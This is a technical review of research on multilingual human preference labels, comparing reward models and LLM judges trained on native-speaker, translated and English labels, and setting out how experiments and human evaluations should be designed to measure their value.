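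Local facts are different because each label concerns a particular fact. A judge that learns which answer correctly explained a holiday in Nepal learns nothing about which bus pass to buy in Lisbon. Training on all four qualities lowered accuracy on local facts, and training on facts alone left it almost unchanged. The larger judge did no better, scoring 36.7% after supervised training and reinforcement learning. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest giving the judge a search engine or other tools, which seems more promising than collecting more labels of the same kind. They also left local facts out when they used the small judge as a reward model.

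Results by language varied even more. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 82.1% in Turkish and 37.9% in Bengali. Accuracy rose in 30 of the 47 language varieties and fell in 13. It rose by 18 points in Romanian and 16 in Gujarati. It fell by 15.4 points in Spanish from Spain but rose by 2.6 in Mexican Spanish.

Whitehouse and colleagues see the contrast between the two kinds of Spanish as a sign that the data captures differences between varieties. But each variety has only about 30 to 40 test pairs. After training, the judge got six fewer of the 39 pairs right for Spain and one more right for Mexico. If training changed whether the judge was right on about 30% of pairs, in either direction at random, a swing of six or more pairs somewhere among the 47 varieties would not be surprising. The gap between Turkish and Bengali is too large to explain by chance, but it existed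 before training. The untrained judge scored 71.8% in Turkish and 41.4% in Bengali, and training lowered the Bengali score by only one pair.

The most extreme result was for Llama4-Scout in romanized Egyptian Arabic, where supervised training raised accuracy from 28% to 94%. About a hundred training pairs are unlikely to have taught the model to judge informal Egyptian writing so well. The labels may follow a simple pattern, such as low grades for both answers whenever they use Arabic script. Learning to check the script is useful, but a team that sees such a jump should read the test items before trusting the result.

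### A judge trained only on multilingual labels

Wang and colleagues have the most surprising result. They trained score-only reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model on different parts of *HelpSteer3-Preference*. One used the English parts (general, science and coding), and another used only the multilingual part, which is about a quarter as large. They then tested both on two benchmarks of right and wrong answers:

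| Test | English labels | Multilingual labels |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, overall | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| RM-Bench, easy items | 92.1% | 86.5% |
| RM-Bench, hard items | 71.1% | 80.0% |
| JudgeBench, overall | 73.7% | 69.4% |

On RM-Bench, "hard" refers to style, not subject matter. An item is easy if the right answer is longer or has more formatting, such as headings and lists, than the wrong one, and hard if the reverse is true. A judge that scores longer answers higher will do well on easy items and badly on hard ones.

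The English-trained model was biased toward long answers. It chose the right answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8% when the wrong answer was long. The accuracy of the model trained on multilingual labels fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3%. When the wrong answer also had formatting, the English-trained model's accuracy was 54.9% and the multilingual model's was 76.7%.

The training data probably explains this. In the multilingual part, preferred answers were on average 3.6% longer than rejected ones, compared with 8.7% in the general part, 10.6% in science and 19.4% in coding. The multilingual labels also contain more near-ties, so annotators may have more often applied the tie-breaking rule, which favours the shorter answer. That would have made the reward model give less weight to length, even if it learned nothing about Korean or French.

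The experiment can't show whether the native speakers made the difference, because too much else changed with the language. The two sets of labels came from different vendors, and most of the English prompts came from WildChat, a larger and more recent collection of conversations than ShareGPT. Translated's annotators also had to be fluent, but not necessarily native speakers.

Wang and colleagues also trained the same Llama model on their earlier English dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, which is similar in size to the multilingual part and uses ShareGPT prompts too. The resulting model scored 77.3% on RM-Bench and 64.5% on the hard items, well below the model trained on multilingual labels. So prompt source and dataset size probably don't explain the result on their own. The annotators, the models that wrote the answers and the languages remain possible explanations. Asking Translated's annotators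 to label 8,000 English pairs would help separate these explanations.

RM-Bench and JudgeBench are both in English, and the paper reports no test of its reward models in any of the 13 languages of the multilingual part, even in its appendices. The results show that labels in other languages can train a good judge of English answers, but not whether the judge got better at judging Korean answers, which is presumably why someone would pay for Korean labels.

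A score-only model trained on both kinds of labels reached 78.5% on RM-Bench and 68.9% on JudgeBench, lower on both tests than either of the models trained on just one kind. Reasoning judges did better with the mixture. Wang and colleagues trained these judges from a 49-billion-parameter model using reinforcement learning, deducting more points the further a judge's scores were from the human ones.

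| Labels used for the reasoning judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| English | 82.8% | 73.4% |
| Multilingual | 84.2% | 72.3% |
| Both | 82.7% | 75.1% |

The gaps between English and multilingual labels are smaller for judges that write out their reasons than for the score-only models, possibly because these judges rely less on response length. They are also more accurate, but they need over 100 times as much computing for each judgement.

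### Do judges trained on English transfer to other languages?

If a judge trained on English labels works just as well in Hindi, a programme has little reason to collect Hindi labels. Some evidence suggests that English training carries over. Whitehouse and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, which found gains from applying reward models trained in one language to others in summarization and dialogue. They also cite a 2025 study by Hong and colleagues, which found that English reward models transferred strongly on M-RewardBench.

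Gureja and colleagues found that a judge's English score correlated strongly with its average score in 23 other languages (0.92), but the drop from English varied widely between judges. In ordinary chat, URM Llama 3.1 8B, a score-only judge, scored about 21 points lower in the other languages than in English, while GPT-4 Turbo scored less than two points lower.

M-RewardBench's general items keep their English labels, so strong transfer there doesn't show that a judge can predict what Indonesian speakers prefer. *mR3* reports that the untrained Qwen3-4B scores 84.5% on M-RewardBench but only 68.8% on *INDOPREF*, whose labels come from Indonesian speakers. The items differ too, so the gap doesn't directly measure what the English labels miss, but it shows that a high score on M-RewardBench doesn't guarantee one on *INDOPREF*.

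*MENLO* offers a more direct test. Whitehouse and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the English pairs alone and tested it on native judgements in all 47 varieties. Overall accuracy slipped from 57.1% to 56.5%, and they conclude that English-only training is not enough. Grouping their results by language gives a clearer picture:

| Test pairs | Untrained | Trained on English only | Trained on all languages |
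|---|---|---|---|
| Four varieties of English (148 pairs) | 45.9% | 50.0% | 45.9% |
| 43 other varieties (1,618 pairs) | 58.2% | 57.0% | 61.3% |

Training the judge on English labels improved its accuracy somewhat in English and lowered it slightly in other languages, while training on labels from all languages improved it only outside English. The differences in English are too small to rely on, at six pairs out of 148. The breakdown by quality in the earlier table fits this pattern. English-only training raised accuracy on general tone by two points across all languages but lowered it on localized tone by three. People in many places may find similar replies kind or engaging, but the polite way to ask for more food differs from place to place.

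This comparison is unfair to English because only four of the 47 varieties are English. The English-only judge had about 400 pairs to learn from, while the other had more than ten times as many, and 400 pairs might have been too few whatever their language. The results of Wu, Hong and *MENLO* therefore don't contradict one another. Wu and Hong concern transfer from English when there is plenty of English data, while *MENLO* shows that a small amount of it didn't help.

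*MENLO* is public, so a team with enough computing power could remove part of this doubt without collecting new labels. It could train one judge on the 400 English pairs, another on 400 pairs from four other varieties, and a third on 400 pairs drawn from all 47. If the third judge did best on the 43 varieties other than English, the amount of data could not be the reason.

### Human votes in a larger mixture

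*mR3* uses human preferences for only part of its training data. The rest consists of questions with known answers in mathematics, coding, safety and general knowledge. *mR3* started with more than three million examples and kept 100,000, in 72 languages. The large open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote the reasoning, and Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to imitate it.

The developers tried both English and the language of the example for the judges' instructions and reasoning. English worked best overall, but training considerably improved the judges' reasoning in other languages, including some very small ones absent from the training data. The 14-billion-parameter version outperformed its teacher model, GPT-OSS-120B, on multilingual tests of judges.

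*mR3* used supervised training because reinforcement learning worked less well, the opposite of *MENLO*'s result. The two results are compatible because *MENLO*'s supervised judges were trained only on grades, while *mR3*'s were also trained on analysis written by a stronger model. A team that has preference labels but no written reasoning can either use reinforcement learning or have a strong model write the reasoning.

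The second option discards useful preference labels. *mR3* kept an example only if GPT-OSS-120B reached the recorded answer in all three language combinations tested. This filter removes errors from mathematics data, but in preference data it removes every case in which the person and the model disagreed, leaving only labels that a programme could have obtained from the model for a few cents. For example, if a Vietnamese speaker rejected a stiff answer that GPT-OSS-120B favoured, that label was not used to train the judge.

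They also dropped examples that a smaller model answered correctly in all five attempts. The remaining examples are difficult cases on which the large model's answer still matched the human label. This filtering is sensible for mathematics problems, but it makes the data a poor test of what native speakers add. Even a large improvement over the untrained model could have come from the mathematics, the safety data or the teacher's reasoning.

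When a native speaker disagrees with a strong model, a programme that pays for native labels could ask a second native speaker to judge the pair without seeing either verdict. If the second speaker agrees with the first, the pair is probably among the most valuable in the dataset, and the team can ask the model to write an analysis that supports the human choice.

### The comparison that would isolate the effect

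None of these projects trained the same model on equal numbers of native, translated and English labels and then tested it on new judgements by native speakers. Such an experiment would need at least three training sets. A fourth would show whether any benefit comes from the people or from the text they read:

| Training set | Prompts and answers | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| English | Written in English | From English speakers |
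| Translated | The same pairs, machine-translated | Carried over from English |
| Relabelled | The same translated pairs | From native speakers |
| Native | Prompts by native speakers, with answers generated in their language | From native speakers |

The relabelled set is the most likely to be left out, but it is needed to answer the central question. It differs from the translated set only in who chose the better answer. If a judge trained on it does better than one trained on the translated set, native speakers' preferences matter even when the text is translated. If only the native set helps, the benefit comes from local prompts and natural answers, possibly in combination with the labels. The team could check whether the labels contribute by having a strong model label the native pairs too, which costs very little.

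*HelpSteer3-Preference* shows what else the team has to hold constant. One vendor should recruit all the annotators, and the guidelines, scale and number of annotations per pair should be the same for every set. The same models should write the answers, and the topics should match as closely as possible. The team should also compare the sets on the difference in length between preferred and rejected answers. If the sets differ, the experiment may end up measuring a preference for short answers, so the team can drop some pairs until they match. After filtering, each training set should have the same number of pairs, and the team should train several judges on each because results vary between runs.

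The test should use new prompts and annotators who did not label the training data. Otherwise, a judge could score well by learning the habits of a few people. The test should score local facts separately, so that failure on them doesn't hide progress on tone. The team should also measure how often another native speaker agrees with the test labels. If the agreement rate is 80%, a judge that scores 78% has little room left to improve.

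Detecting a small gap in accuracy between two judges would take a far larger test in each language than *MENLO*'s. If exactly one of the judges is right on a quarter of the test pairs, a team would need about 780 pairs in that language for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap, and about 2,200 for a three-point gap. With 38 pairs, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 23 points or more.

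With 2,000 pairs in each training set and 800 in the test, the programme would need 4,800 labels from native speakers for each language. At the illustrative price of $11.25 per label plus $4,000 for set-up, these would cost $58,000 per language. The English labels would add $26,500, but every language could share them. This is a lot for a university group but little for a company about to order native labels in 20 languages. Two languages would be enough to start, ideally one that models already write well, such as Spanish, and one in which their answers still sound translated.

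## Testing whether models trained with those labels improved

A better judge is useful only if it leads to a better policy model. It doesn't always, because the policy model may start to write kinds of answers that weren't in the judge's training data. The most direct test is to ask native speakers whether they prefer the new model's answers to the old one's. *MENLO* has the clearest such test among the projects that have trained policy models on multilingual preferences or with multilingual judges.

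### What people thought of the model trained with MENLO's judge

Whitehouse and colleagues used one copy of Qwen3-4B as the policy model and another, which they had trained on native speakers' ratings, as the judge. They used 3,000 training prompts that covered fluency, tone and localized tone, but not local facts.

The policy model wrote eight answers to each prompt. The judge graded them in pairs, giving each answer a score from 1 to 5. An answer's reward was its average score across its comparisons. The team removed a length adjustment from the training formula because answers grew too long with it.

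The original and trained models then answered 1,398 test prompts. Three model judges compared the answers, which were shown in random order. The team excluded the judge used in training because the policy model had learned to produce answers that judge rated highly. Native speakers also compared the answers in ten of the 47 language varieties: Modern Standard Arabic, German, US English, French, Hindi, romanized Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese.

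| Who compared the answers | Varieties | Preferred the trained model | Preferred the original | Gain on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama4-Scout, trained on *MENLO* | 47 | 63.9% | 9.2% | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-32B | 47 | 72.5% | 21.9% | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47 | 77.9% | 11.3% | 1.16 |
| Llama4-Scout, trained on *MENLO* | 10 | 69.7% | 9.6% | 0.86 |
| Native speakers | 10 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 0.36 |

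Native speakers confirmed that the model had improved, preferring its new answers to the original ones by 20.5 percentage points. With about 300 test prompts across the ten varieties, a lead that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the speakers still preferred the original answer more than a third of the time, while the trained Llama4-Scout judge did so less than a tenth of the time.

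The judge was too lenient mainly towards the trained model, giving its answers an average grade of 4.22, while people gave them 3.67. For the original model, the averages were almost the same, at 3.36 from the judge and 3.31 from people. A team that had checked the judge only on the original model's answers would have missed nearly all of the disagreement.

The experiment doesn't show how much the native labels contributed, because it didn't include a comparison with an untrained Qwen3-4B judge. That judge was only three percentage points less accurate on *MENLO*'s preferences and could have used the same grading guides, so a policy model trained with it might have improved just as much.

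### Do judges reward a caricature?

Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that model judges may favour "a stylistic caricature of native-like quality". A judge might learn, for instance, that good Brazilian answers often contain a friendly greeting and an informal expression. The policy model could then get a higher reward by putting three such expressions in every paragraph, which a Brazilian would find forced.

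This is plausible, but the judges may also have given too much weight to length or formatting, or missed errors that people noticed. The model judges' scores rose most for general tone (1.04 points), compared with 0.89 each for fluency and localized tone. If people saw a much smaller gain in general tone too, the problem might be exaggerated warmth or enthusiasm rather than too much local colour. Human grades for each quality would help distinguish between these explanations.

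A direct test would vary only the local style. Native writers could take 50 good answers in each language and make three versions of each: one without local expressions, one with two and one with six. The versions should contain the same facts and be about the same length. If the guess is right, the judge's grades will keep rising as the writers add expressions, while other native speakers' grades will rise and then fall.

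The team could also read the answers on which people and the judge disagreed, and count the idioms, greetings, headings and words in them. It could then have people rate answers the model gave at several points during training. If the judge's grades keep climbing after people's grades level off, the team should use an earlier version of the model.

### Training directly on cultural preferences

For *CARE*, Guo and colleagues trained policy models directly on native speakers' preferences, without a separate judge. The dataset has 3,490 questions, of which 1,718 are in Chinese, 862 in Arabic and 910 in Japanese. Many came from existing datasets, including Aya, after annotators removed general questions such as how many hearts an octopus has. Native speakers who had lived abroad added questions about everyday habits that people rarely write down, such as whether the time on a Chinese cinema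 ticket is when the trailers or the film starts.

Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators rated models' answers to these questions from 1 to 10. Additional annotators rated a sample, and their ratings agreed closely with the first group's (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 to 0.92). Annotators were instructed to rely on a reference answer, which probably increased agreement. The ratings therefore partly measure how well answers match the reference, and they reflect speakers' preferences less directly.

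The researchers set aside 150 questions per language for testing. They used DPO to train four models of seven to nine billion parameters on the best and worst answers to each remaining question. Two related methods, KTO and SimPO, gave broadly similar results.

GPT-4o scored the trained models' answers from 1 to 10 by comparing them with human-written references. Average scores rose for all four models in all three languages, by anything from 0.01 points (Mistral in Japanese) to 1.10 (Llama in Chinese). The Chinese results include every set of preference data used for comparison:

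| Preference data | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.49 | 7.29 | 3.78 | 3.53 |
| UltraFeedback, translated from English | 6.38 | 7.55 | 4.16 | 3.31 |
| OpenOrca, translated from English | 6.26 | 7.43 | 3.26 | 3.48 |
| HelpSteer3, Chinese part | 6.13 | 7.00 | 3.28 | 3.69 |
| *CARE* | 6.90 | 7.61 | 4.89 | 3.61 |

*CARE* did best for three of the four models. In Arabic and Japanese it also beat almost every alternative, although translated UltraFeedback was ahead by 0.01 points for Llama in Arabic. Guo and colleagues emphasize that *CARE* outperformed datasets with 3 to 17 times as many pairs, a range that refers to OpenOrca in Arabic and Japanese. In Chinese, *CARE* had about 1,500 training questions, compared with 1,700 to 2,000 pairs in the translated sets and 1,100 in HelpSteer3.

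*CARE* also differs from the other datasets in subject, which weakens the evidence for native labels. Its training and test questions are both about culture, while the others cover general requests. HelpSteer3 has human labels on prompts written in Chinese, yet training on it lowered the scores of three models. It also did worse than UltraFeedback for three models, even though UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4 and its text was machine-translated. On this test, the subject of the questions may have mattered more than who labelled the answers.

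Another comparison, with a method called MAPO, comes closer to isolating the effect of the human ratings. It used *CARE*'s questions but had each model write its own answers, which a small translation model ranked. Averaged over the four models and three languages, MAPO raised scores by 0.27 points, compared with 0.38 for DPO on the human ratings. MAPO therefore achieved about 70% of DPO's gain without human preferences, although people had still chosen or written the questions. It changed the answers as well as the labels, so we can't attribute the remaining 0.11 points to the annotators alone.

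Neither comparison shows whether native annotators did better than non-native ones would have, because *CARE* has no non-native group. A separate experiment compared questions about the speakers' own culture with questions about other cultures, all in the local language. Llama did best on questions about the local culture after training on an equal mixture of both. This result is useful for choosing prompts but not for deciding which annotators to hire.

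Guo and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93 between GPT-4o's scores and native speakers' ratings. This suggests that GPT-4o can recognize a correct answer when it has a reference. But GPT-4o was also one of the nine models that wrote *CARE*'s answers, so a model trained on the preferred answers may have picked up some of GPT-4o's habits. *MENLO* shows that a judge's scores can be close to people's before a model is trained and too high afterwards. A blind comparison by new Chinese, Arabic and Japanese speakers would show whether that happened here.

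For Japanese, more text helped far more than preference labels. Llama's score rose from 2.63 to 3.11 after training on *CARE*. Swallow, a version of the same model with extra training on Japanese text, scored 5.69 without *CARE* and 6.01 with it. If a model barely knows a language or its culture, a programme should probably spend money on text before buying many comparisons. Labels can teach a model which of its possible answers people prefer, but they are an inefficient way to teach it many missing facts.

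### The HelpSteer3 models and English tests

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with three reward models. One was trained on HelpSteer3's English labels and another on its multilingual labels. The third was an earlier reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward.

The policy model was trained with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out. The model writes four answers to a prompt, and the method compares each answer's reward with the average of the other three. If the rewards are 2, 3, 5 and 6, the best answer is 2.67 above the average of the others and the worst is 2.67 below, so training makes the best answer more likely and the worst less likely.

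The team tested the results on three sets of requests, which cover subjects such as writing, planning and coding:

| Reward model used | Reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench | MT Bench | Arena Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 8.29 | 62.4 | 52.5 |
| Multilingual labels | 82.4% | 8.81 | 69.8 | 55.5 |
| Earlier reward model | 70.7% | 9.04 | 80.7 | 58.9 |
| English labels | 79.9% | 9.24 | 87.0 | 60.0 |

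The reward model with the highest accuracy on RM-Bench produced the smallest improvement in the policy model, so a programme can't rely on benchmark accuracy alone to choose a reward model.

The prompts may explain much of this. Each policy model was trained on prompts from its reward model's training data, so the one trained with the multilingual reward model got mostly multilingual prompts, which Wang and colleagues suspect were easier. The annotators had also skipped multilingual tasks that required coding. On WildBench's coding tasks, training with the English reward model raised the score from 51.7 to 62.0, while training with the multilingual one raised it to 54.7. Style may also have contributed. The multilingual reward model gave less weight to length and formatting. If the models used as judges in these tests give higher scores to long, well-formatted answers, that would favour policy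 models trained with the other two reward models.

These tests mostly measure how well the model answers in English, so we can't tell from them whether the multilingual labels were worthwhile. They do show that labels from other languages didn't harm the model's English and improved it somewhat. The obvious next test is to give both new policy models the same Korean, French and Polish prompts and ask speakers of those languages to compare the answers. Both models should first be trained on the same mixture of prompts, to separate the effect of the labels from that of the prompts.

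### A cheaper method without new human labels

Zhang and colleagues tried to improve models in several languages without collecting any preferences. For their method, *CROCO*, they machine-translated the prompts from 20,000 English examples into six other European languages. The model generates 64 answers to each prompt, and a reward model trained on English preferences scores them. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one, and the answer whose score is closest to two standard deviations below the average becomes the rejected one. The model then trains on these pairs with DPO.

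The reward model's scores don't need to be comparable across languages. If it scores every Danish answer five points too low, the order of the Danish answers and the pairs stay the same. But if it consistently scores stiff Danish above natural Danish, the method will train the policy model to write stiffly.

The researchers tested *CROCO* on EuroLLM-9B and a three-billion-parameter Aya model. Training on all seven languages together made only small changes to the models' scores on EuroEval, a set of language and knowledge tests. EuroLLM matched or beat its original score in six of the seven languages, with changes between −1.3 and +1.2 points. The Aya model improved in four. By contrast, training the Aya model on the translated examples as demonstrations lowered its scores in every language, by up to 11.3 points.

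The gains were larger on open-ended coding, writing and mathematics requests. The figures below are win rates against the original model, adjusted for answer length, and 50% means no difference:

| Judge | EuroLLM-9B, seven languages | Aya 3B, seven languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% to 58.4% | 55.5% to 66.3% |
| Magistral-Small-2509 | 51.1% to 56.9% | 47.4% to 54.9% |

EuroLLM also improved in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh when the team trained it on each language separately. This suggests the method can help in languages with few available annotators, although the improvement was measured using a model as the judge.

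No people rated the answers in *CROCO*, and the more favourable judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, belongs to the same family as the model underlying the reward model, so the two may share some preferences. In *MENLO*, counting each tie as half a win, the trained model's win rate was 80% according to the judge but 60% according to people, which made its lead over 50% about two thirds smaller. If EuroLLM's leads under the Qwen judge in *CROCO* shrank by the same proportion, its win rates would fall to between 51% and 53%. The reduction might not be the same, but a gain of a few points could easily vanish.

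*CROCO* is still a useful baseline for programmes that pay native speakers, because a model trained on their labels should do better than one trained with the *CROCO* method, not just better than the original model. EuroLLM also benefited less from training on the Aya model's answers than on its own. Native speakers' labels may therefore be more useful if they compare answers from the model the programme plans to train, rather than from a collection of other models.

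### Running the final check

The raters should be new, as in a test of the judge, because the policy model may have learned the habits of the people who supplied the training labels. They should come from the places where people will use the model, and no one person should provide most of the ratings in a language. The prompts should also be new, and some should be written by speakers who did not help design the training prompts.

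Raters also shouldn't know which model wrote which answer. The software should randomise the order of the answers separately for each prompt, so that a rater who tends to pick the first answer won't favour either model. *MENLO*'s human raters followed the same guidelines as the original annotators. This makes the results comparable, but the raters may reward the same features that the judge learned from those guidelines. It would be better to ask raters which answer they would rather receive before asking them about content, language and tone.

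Three comparisons would answer most of a programme's questions:

| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Model trained with native labels against the original | Whether training helped |
| Model trained with native labels against one trained with a cheaper judge | Whether the native labels added anything |
| Two answers from the original model, on a small sample | Whether raters favour one position |

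For the second comparison, both models should start from the same version and use the same prompts, training method and amount of compute. The cheaper judge could be a language model given the same grading guide without further training, or a reward model trained on English labels.

The programme should report wins, losses and ties for each language, because an average can hide that the new model is much worse in one of them. Suppose speakers of nine languages prefer the new model by 60% to 30%, while speakers of a tenth prefer the original by 75% to 15%. The new model would still win on average, by 55.5% to 34.5%, almost the same as *MENLO*'s human result.

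*MENLO* had about 30 test prompts per variety, too few for reliable results in each. If people prefer the new model by 55% to 35%, a team needs about 170 prompts in that language for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a lead of 50% to 40%, it needs about 700. Adding prompts helps more than collecting many ratings of the same few, although a second person should judge some of the prompts to measure agreement. A programme that can't afford enough human ratings in every language could use model judges to check all of them for problems and keep human raters for the languages it is about to release.

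Before seeing the ratings, the team should decide what result would justify releasing the new model in each language. If speakers of a language prefer the original model, the team can keep using it for that language while a coordinator reads the new model's rejected answers and works out what the reward model was scoring highly.
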